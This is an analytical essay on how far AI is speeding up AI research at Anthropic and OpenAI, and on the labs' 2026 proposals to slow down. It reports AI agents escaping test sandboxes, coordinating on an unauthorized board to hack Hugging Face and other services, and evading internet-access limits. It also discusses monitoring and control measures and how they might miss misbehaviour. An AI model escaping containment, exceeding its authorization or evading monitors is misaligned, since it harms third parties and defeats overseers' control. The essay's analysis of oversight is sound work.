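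A share of the code is not a share of the labor. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If she still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80 percent, yet it has saved her no typing at all. Anthropic's figures leave room for this. If output rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent is still 1.6 times everything the engineer added in 2024. (Some of that remainder is code that other programs generated, and some is Claude's work that the company's records failed to credit.)

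Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives another reason to doubt it, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. His model assumes that every finding needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, even instant coding could only double the number of findings, and the amount of code would double with it. Under these assumptions, an eightfold rise in code must include a lot that people would not have bothered to write before.

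Such code can still be valuable. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, which is presumably why nobody had done it earlier.

### The part that does not get faster

Computer engineers know the underlying principle as Amdahl's law. The steps that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 of those days' work ten times faster. The 80 days shrink to eight, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*,

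overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

At the top of the table, making the AI faster hardly matters, because the work people still do limits the overall speed. Near the bottom, with very fast AI, raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent makes the whole job ten times faster. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its work with only modest gains in speed, then speed up sharply as it automates the last few tasks.

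Anthropic's engineers already cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so the company now has Claude check every proposed change as well. In a test on past changes, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's website. That is useful, but human review is also a form of control. If a company lets AI approve AI-written code instead, it works faster but its staff see less of what they are building.

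### Doing the work and choosing it

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without failing certain checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

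The figure of 52 depends on how much waste the starting code contains, as Anthropic points out, so it does not show how much faster the company can train its real models. Engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from code that costs millions of dollars to run. The rise from three to 52 on the same task is better evidence of progress, though only on tasks of this kind.

A second experiment is closer to real research and concerns control. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100 percent meant matching the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

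This is encouraging for people who hope AI will do alignment research, but the comparison makes the agents look better than they were. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' time. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred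 the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a researcher who always followed the model's advice would do better about 42 percent of the time and would usually do worse.

Two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026 fit this pattern. AI agents did the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally worked on those questions rejected the results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, though they show that agents can write working code and still produce research that experts won't accept.

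Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, and it would mean that AI can speed up research a great deal without good judgment. But someone still has to notice when a line of work has reached a dead end, and running more experiments makes that a larger part of the job.

### OpenAI's research intern

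On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements.

By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labor, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* treats the 3.1 as a measure of how much work people hand over, not of how many researchers the agents could replace. This is right, because an agent that spends a day on a failed approach still adds a day to the total.

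The rate of human intervention is more informative. Over six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction. The time the agents saved is harder to estimate, because the figure counts all tasks with an intervention alike. A ten-minute correction in an eight-hour task leaves nearly all the benefit, while a task that somebody has to watch throughout may save no time.

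OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether the agents succeeded at their tasks, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. On this measure, success rates generally rose from January to July. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is skeptical of an intelligence explosion, read the company's data on real research tasks as flat. Either way, success rates don't measure how fast research is moving. Researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but OpenAI notes that they also had much more computing power than in 2025. High-level planning still made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

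### Anthropic's automation index

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published an attempt to measure AI's role in all of its research on one scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale's six levels, which come from the research group Epoch AI. They run from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

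Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The share of work rated AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was rated AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

A model that rates work by related models may score it too highly, and outsiders cannot see the records. The index also depends on where the line between two levels falls. If many tasks were just short of "leads" in February, a small improvement could have moved them all to that level at once. The rise is therefore good evidence that people delegate more, but weaker evidence that the models improved by anything close to 26-fold.

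Converting the index into a speedup requires further assumptions. Suppose AI makes the 26 percent of the work that it leads ten times faster and another 65 percent twice as fast, while the last 9 percent stays the same. The work as a whole would then go about 2.3 times faster if those percentages are shares of the time it took before AI, but about 4 times faster if they are shares of the time it takes now.

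Anthropic published figures about control at the same time. About 30,000 agents were at work at any moment on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of a billion decisions in August. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people looked at about 50 of them. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block, and anyone trying to tell which would have to rely mostly on those 50 records.

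In one sample week in July, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 percent of the part used for AI-driven work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's warning that safety research may take a lot of people's time without needing much computing. Still, safety's share of the AI-driven work was twice its overall share, so automation does not have to favor capability.

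### Asking researchers and timing them

Another approach is to ask people how much faster they work. In March, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the figure at about 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier.

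Such estimates have been unreliable. In an early 2025 study, METR found that software developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. In a follow-up published in February (METR 2026), developers who returned from the first study took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, but neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to be missing from the experiment.

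Both trials studied open-source developers, the first using AI from early 2025 and the second using AI from late 2025, so they are weak evidence about researchers using an unreleased model in October 2026. But they are a reason to distrust the surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticized the sample size and question framing of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case. Anthropic accepts that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold.

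### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these figures describe parts of the process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best attempt so far to measure the outcome. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

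The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute more quickly. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

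This contradicts much of what Anthropic had published weeks earlier, though less than it first seems. The company's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. But the card did put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Thezvi adds that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that there was one jump with Mythos and no change in the underlying pace.

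METR's estimate has serious weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The drop may be because Anthropic sped up more than its rivals. The comparison may also be uneven, since METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models but probably not those of other companies.

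The tests consist of tasks with clear answers, at which AI is improving fastest. The baseline, progress from 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 20 percent higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including the grounds for attributing the acceleration to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence the public most needs to judge the danger would also increase that danger. Giving inspectors confidential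 access is a reasonable compromise, but people then have to trust the inspectors.

There is some reason to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also criticized its host, finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

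### From a doubling back to the researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation runs backward through the bottlenecks:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only software has sped up, it must have more than doubled its pace to double the total. When each source supplied half of the old progress, software has to go three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses two to three times.
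2. Better software comes from researchers' labor and from experiments, which need compute. If the two matter equally, multiplying labor by four only doubles the pace of software. The gain in labor is therefore the square of the gain in software, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labor. After several months of this, she puts the gain at about ten times.

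She compares this to a bubble in which ten days pass for researchers for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another.

Her result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, which she finds striking. The agreement supports her result less than it seems to, because METR regarded the staff's answers as very weak evidence and the second step is extremely sensitive to the weight it assumes for labor relative to compute. If software progress is three times as fast, labor's gain is nine times when labor and compute have equal weight, about five times when labor's weight is 70 percent, and about 39 times when it is 30 percent.

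A tenfold gain in labor is also hard to reconcile with the other measurements. By Amdahl's law, it would mean that the human part of the work now takes at most a tenth of the time the whole job once took. Yet AI led only 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August, and OpenAI's researchers had to step in on most of the longer tasks. Newer models may have closed much of that gap by October. If they have not, either compute matters less than Cotra assumes or progress has not doubled.

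### Whether the gains compound

A doubled pace could be a one-time increase or the start of a continuing acceleration. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over a whole year, so it can't be used to tell which. If the pace stays where it is, Anthropic will make two years' worth of progress every year. Cotra argues that if the pace keeps rising, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

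One improvement in AI affects the next through several stages, and the effect shrinks at each. Suppose a new model makes researchers' labor 40 percent more productive. If labor and compute are equally important, software progress speeds up by about 18 percent. If software accounts for half of all progress, total progress speeds up by about 9 percent. The next gain of the same size will then come sooner only if it requires less than 9 percent more progress than the last one did. The growth models express the same question of returns as *r*, but this calculation shows the bottlenecks explicitly.

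Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also trace the feedback loop through separate bottlenecks and judge it "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. METR's finding is consistent with this, because AI can double the pace of research once even if the loop is too weak to double it again. But the loop may get stronger, because bottlenecks can disappear as AI takes over the tasks that cause them.

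METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would hold back further progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the 11 weeks. Readers cannot check the analysis because Anthropic also removed it.

A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others reports that some tentative projections have AI carrying out months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is later than Cotra's extrapolation but still much sooner than most institutions plan for. Forecasts have also been too cautious this year. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

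Anthropic's safety policy calls for a response to such gains once progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has passed that threshold, while Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" it. They differ partly over the baseline. METR compared recent progress with an average period, and comparing it with the fastest earlier period would give a smaller speedup.

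People still direct the work, which matters a great deal to the case for putting control first. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and that it cannot yet make the most important contributions to a new model by itself. Development has probably not reached what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which human restraint would have little effect. A company can still slow the loop by keeping its newest model away from its own researchers, as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, announced on 30 November, would do.

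## The laboratories' proposals to slow down, July to December 2026

Anthropic's waiting period is one of several restrictions that leading laboratories placed on their own work in the second half of 2026. None of them had paused in 2023, when tens of thousands of people asked them to. By the end of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted limits on how fast, or how far, AI may advance. Two reasons for the change were faster research and a break-in in July.

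### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems. It intended the agents to work separately, inside closed environments, but between 11 and 13 July many of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it.

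METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* adds that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had shared such a board for months of training, and the company noticed only after the break-in.

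OpenAI's containment and monitoring had failed at the same time as its alignment.

MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had entered three organizations' systems without permission during tests, and that a Meta model had hacked another company. It also reports that OpenAI's agents had reached four services besides Hugging Face.

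### OpenAI stops and starts

OpenAI halted some of its own work in response. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, as Axios reported, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press connected this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

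A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

OpenAI's August and September pauses followed failures. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to how an if-then commitment should work, because the company tested the model, did not like the result and held it back from the public. None of this stopped the series for long, and by late November OpenAI was publishing scores for GPT-6.2 and for a stronger internal model.

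Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had expected more such pauses. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

### A letter from the staff

In late July, soon after the break-in became public, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it did not call for the slowdown itself. This was more cautious than the 2023 open letter, which had called on laboratories to stop training at once.

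The laboratories argue that automated research might make AI too capable for people to understand or control, so society may need to slow development to gain time. But they also say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the full text, which had 1,224 signatures, and reproduces a count that the researcher Andrew Trask made on 28 July, when there were slightly fewer:

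| Company | Share of employees who had signed (staff numbers from LinkedIn) | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 10% | 546 |
| OpenAI | about 3% | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2% | 199 |

Most employees did not sign. They may have disagreed, or they may just not have been asked. A much larger share of senior people signed, including Pachocki, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 over its priorities and now works at Anthropic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

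OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had mentioned a stronger idea, a collective agreement to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year, as well as an international authority that could inspect large projects. But by 2026 the tools for enforcing such an agreement still did not exist, and the employees were in effect asking governments to start on work that their own industry had described three years earlier.

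Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was much too gentle. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a statement by praising its potential to improve commuting. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could constrain a superintelligent machine that improved itself. In reply, thezvi said the letter was deliberately vague, because people who think a slowdown is urgent and people who think it may never be necessary can both want the option of slowing down.

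The letter is better evidence of what its signatories fear than of what their employers would give up, because a laboratory can develop tools for a future slowdown while giving up almost nothing today.

### What changed Amodei's mind

About six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must begin to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He added that progress would still seem fast.

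He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He considered the models of 2026 an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, so he expected an extra year or two to be valuable.

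The comparison with bacteria is fair for alignment experiments. But the 2023 letter also called for time to set up regulators, audits and liability rules, which legislators could work on without a more capable model. Amodei's own proposals of November 2026 consist largely of the same measures.

Two developments had changed Amodei's view. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It had done little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast, but people can check it by September 2027.

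He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its promises and examine how it trains its models. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei wanted an exemption for this purpose.
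- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei described four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

Outside evaluators come first because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can see whether a company is keeping it. OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and no outsider was there to check.

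Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay.

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing stronger models despite their calls to slow down, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Anthropic released two more in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

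### Five principles and a waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what he wanted Congress to pass. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that companies could build it safely. But he thought companies needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

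His principles would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes each of them, and the table sets them beside what Anthropic has done of its own accord:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before release, and also when training or internal use of a new frontier model begins; publication of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
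| Testing and auditing | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model's release, training or internal use | Agreed to an outside assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | Has begun working with evaluators |
| A limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors, which an agency could extend | A trial wait of 14 days |
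| Safety standards that rise with capability | Power to block training or deployment of models that fall short | Has delayed its next model |

The safety standards set the order in which work must happen, while the waiting period slows development. Anthropic also reallocated staff. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay, that Anthropic used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models.

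The six-week delay set Anthropic's research back by less than six weeks, because its smaller projects continued. Its engineers will start in January with six more weeks of ideas, and the model may be better as a result. But the delay could still matter competitively, because American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart, as Amodei pointed out. A company with a three-month lead could lose half of it in six weeks.

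Anthropic's trial imposes a 14-day waiting period on each newly trained model that advances the frontier. During that time, the model may not work on improving future models, though it may do safety and security research once the company has judged it safe for internal use. Amodei compared the process to a nuclear reactor and said the wait would be "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

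How much does such a wait slow things down? Researchers don't stop work while they wait. They carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new one would make them *k* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, they get through what would have taken only *w* ÷ *k* days with the new model, so the wait costs them

*w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *k*) days.

| How much faster the new model makes research | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
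|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule causes little delay when each model is only slightly better than the last, but a delay of nearly the whole wait when a model is much better. A good speed limit should work this way, and a fixed yearly pause would not. The rule also limits the number of generations a year if each model helps build the next. A 90-day wait allows at most four and a 60-day wait at most six, but a 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and for now the main benefit is probably that people get two weeks to examine a new model before it starts influencing the next.

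A company could get around the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of which counts as a big enough advance to trigger the wait. Somebody also has to decide when training is finished, which is not obvious if developers keep adjusting a model for months. The exemption for safety research is sensible, but some safety work also makes models more capable, as Belrose pointed out in 2023. An evaluator inside the company could notice such abuses, but an agency that only read the company's reports would probably miss them.

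### A ceiling relative to people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. Its first principle is that there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Its second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

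Requiring safeguards before greater capability is a familiar idea, but limiting AI's capability relative to people is more unusual. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In their view, alignment is not enough, because people who cannot follow what a system is doing have no real say in it, however kindly it treats them. Most advocates of alignment, by contrast, hope that it will make very capable systems safe. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

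A limit needs a measure. OpenAI proposes *perplexity*, used together with other tests. Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity shows how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually followed. OpenAI reports the logarithm:

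log-perplexity = − average of ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability of the correct token, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and recent models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (a geometric average) has risen from about 37 percent to 40 percent and then to more than 45 percent. That small improvement in guessing the next token takes in everything from the original ChatGPT to models that are transforming computer security and mathematics.

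A limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage because it applies to how well a model predicts text, so it would also cover a strong model trained on few chips. Perplexity also remains a useful measure after models have mastered the ordinary tests.

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses of the score that Pachocki acknowledged. Laboratories use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not capture improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since no text is completely predictable, and near that floor a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large gain in ability.

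The most serious weakness is that perplexity misses much of what models gain in later training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have distorted some of them. In those almost three years, the models learned to reason and to work as agents. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Other tests would have to measure what perplexity misses, and choosing them would bring back the arguments that a single number was meant to settle.

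Perplexity also has no point that marks human intelligence. A model's score can show that it is better than the last model, but not how far it exceeds people, which is the gap Altman and Brockman want to limit. They more practically suggest that developers should not pass the first threshold until they can monitor what their models are doing. OpenAI says this monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

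PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither an initial limit nor a date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. In its view, the two companies differ mainly in who decides, since OpenAI relies on an agreement among laboratories and Amodei wants a law. Amodei's proposal is more credible, because a company that broke an informal agreement would lose only its reputation, and a voluntary agreement among competitors might be illegal.

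### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the September proposal within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "Whoever wins AI, wins", The New Indian Express reports. He then told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", in a speech quoted by Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. According to Alberto, Beijing also dismissed the essay, calling it a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

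The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei wants the United States to slow down and also to protect its lead over China through tighter controls on chips and on copying models, which must look to Beijing like a request to accept second place. He now supports three bills to tighten these controls, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that lawmakers were negotiating to add them to a defense bill.

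The New Indian Express analyzes the problem with a game from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the game, two rivals' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how unsure they are that there is a prize at all. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei's plan assumes this case and tries to stop the sprint with export controls. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the follower comes to believe that a catastrophe would do serious harm, and taking away its chips does not persuade it of that. Carlsmith attached the same condition to his stag hunt.

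That is a good reason to share evidence of incidents with China, but not much of a reason to oppose export controls, which could still gain time while beliefs change. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. Suppose Congress imposed a 60-day wait, each new model doubled the speed of research, and a company built three such models a year. By the earlier formula, the company would lose 90 days a year, and a Chinese rival that never slowed down would close the gap in two to four years. That loss is significant, but it leaves time for negotiations, and the two governments have at least begun to talk. In September the White House announced a channel for them to report AI incidents to each other.

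Inspection is a harder problem. Amodei took the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for an international speed limit on AI self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express says nobody has built the speedometer such a limit would need. METR's autumn study of Anthropic was a first attempt to measure that speed, but it required long access to the company's internal data and still produced only a rough estimate. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to give the other's inspectors that kind of access.

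### Who gains from a slower race

Another objection concerns Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. The sale, on 19 November, raised $81 billion, the most in history. Karpf doubts that the industry should be trusted to regulate itself.

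A general slowdown suits the leader because it tends to preserve the current ranking, while a delay that binds only the leader helps its rivals catch up. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore counts somewhat in Amodei's favor. So do his other demands, since a company looking for protection would normally ask for immunity and a single lenient federal law. According to thezvi, Amodei opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely.

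WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the November essay. Investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin Anthropic. But other news about the company was circulating that day, so the rise is poor evidence that caution costs a company little or that the delay was an empty gesture.

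*The Blaze* raised a different doubt about Amodei. Its article *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019, when he was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that it would be used to produce fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive. That false alarm is a reason to ask for evidence, as the article does. By 2026, though, there was some evidence, because agents had broken into other companies.

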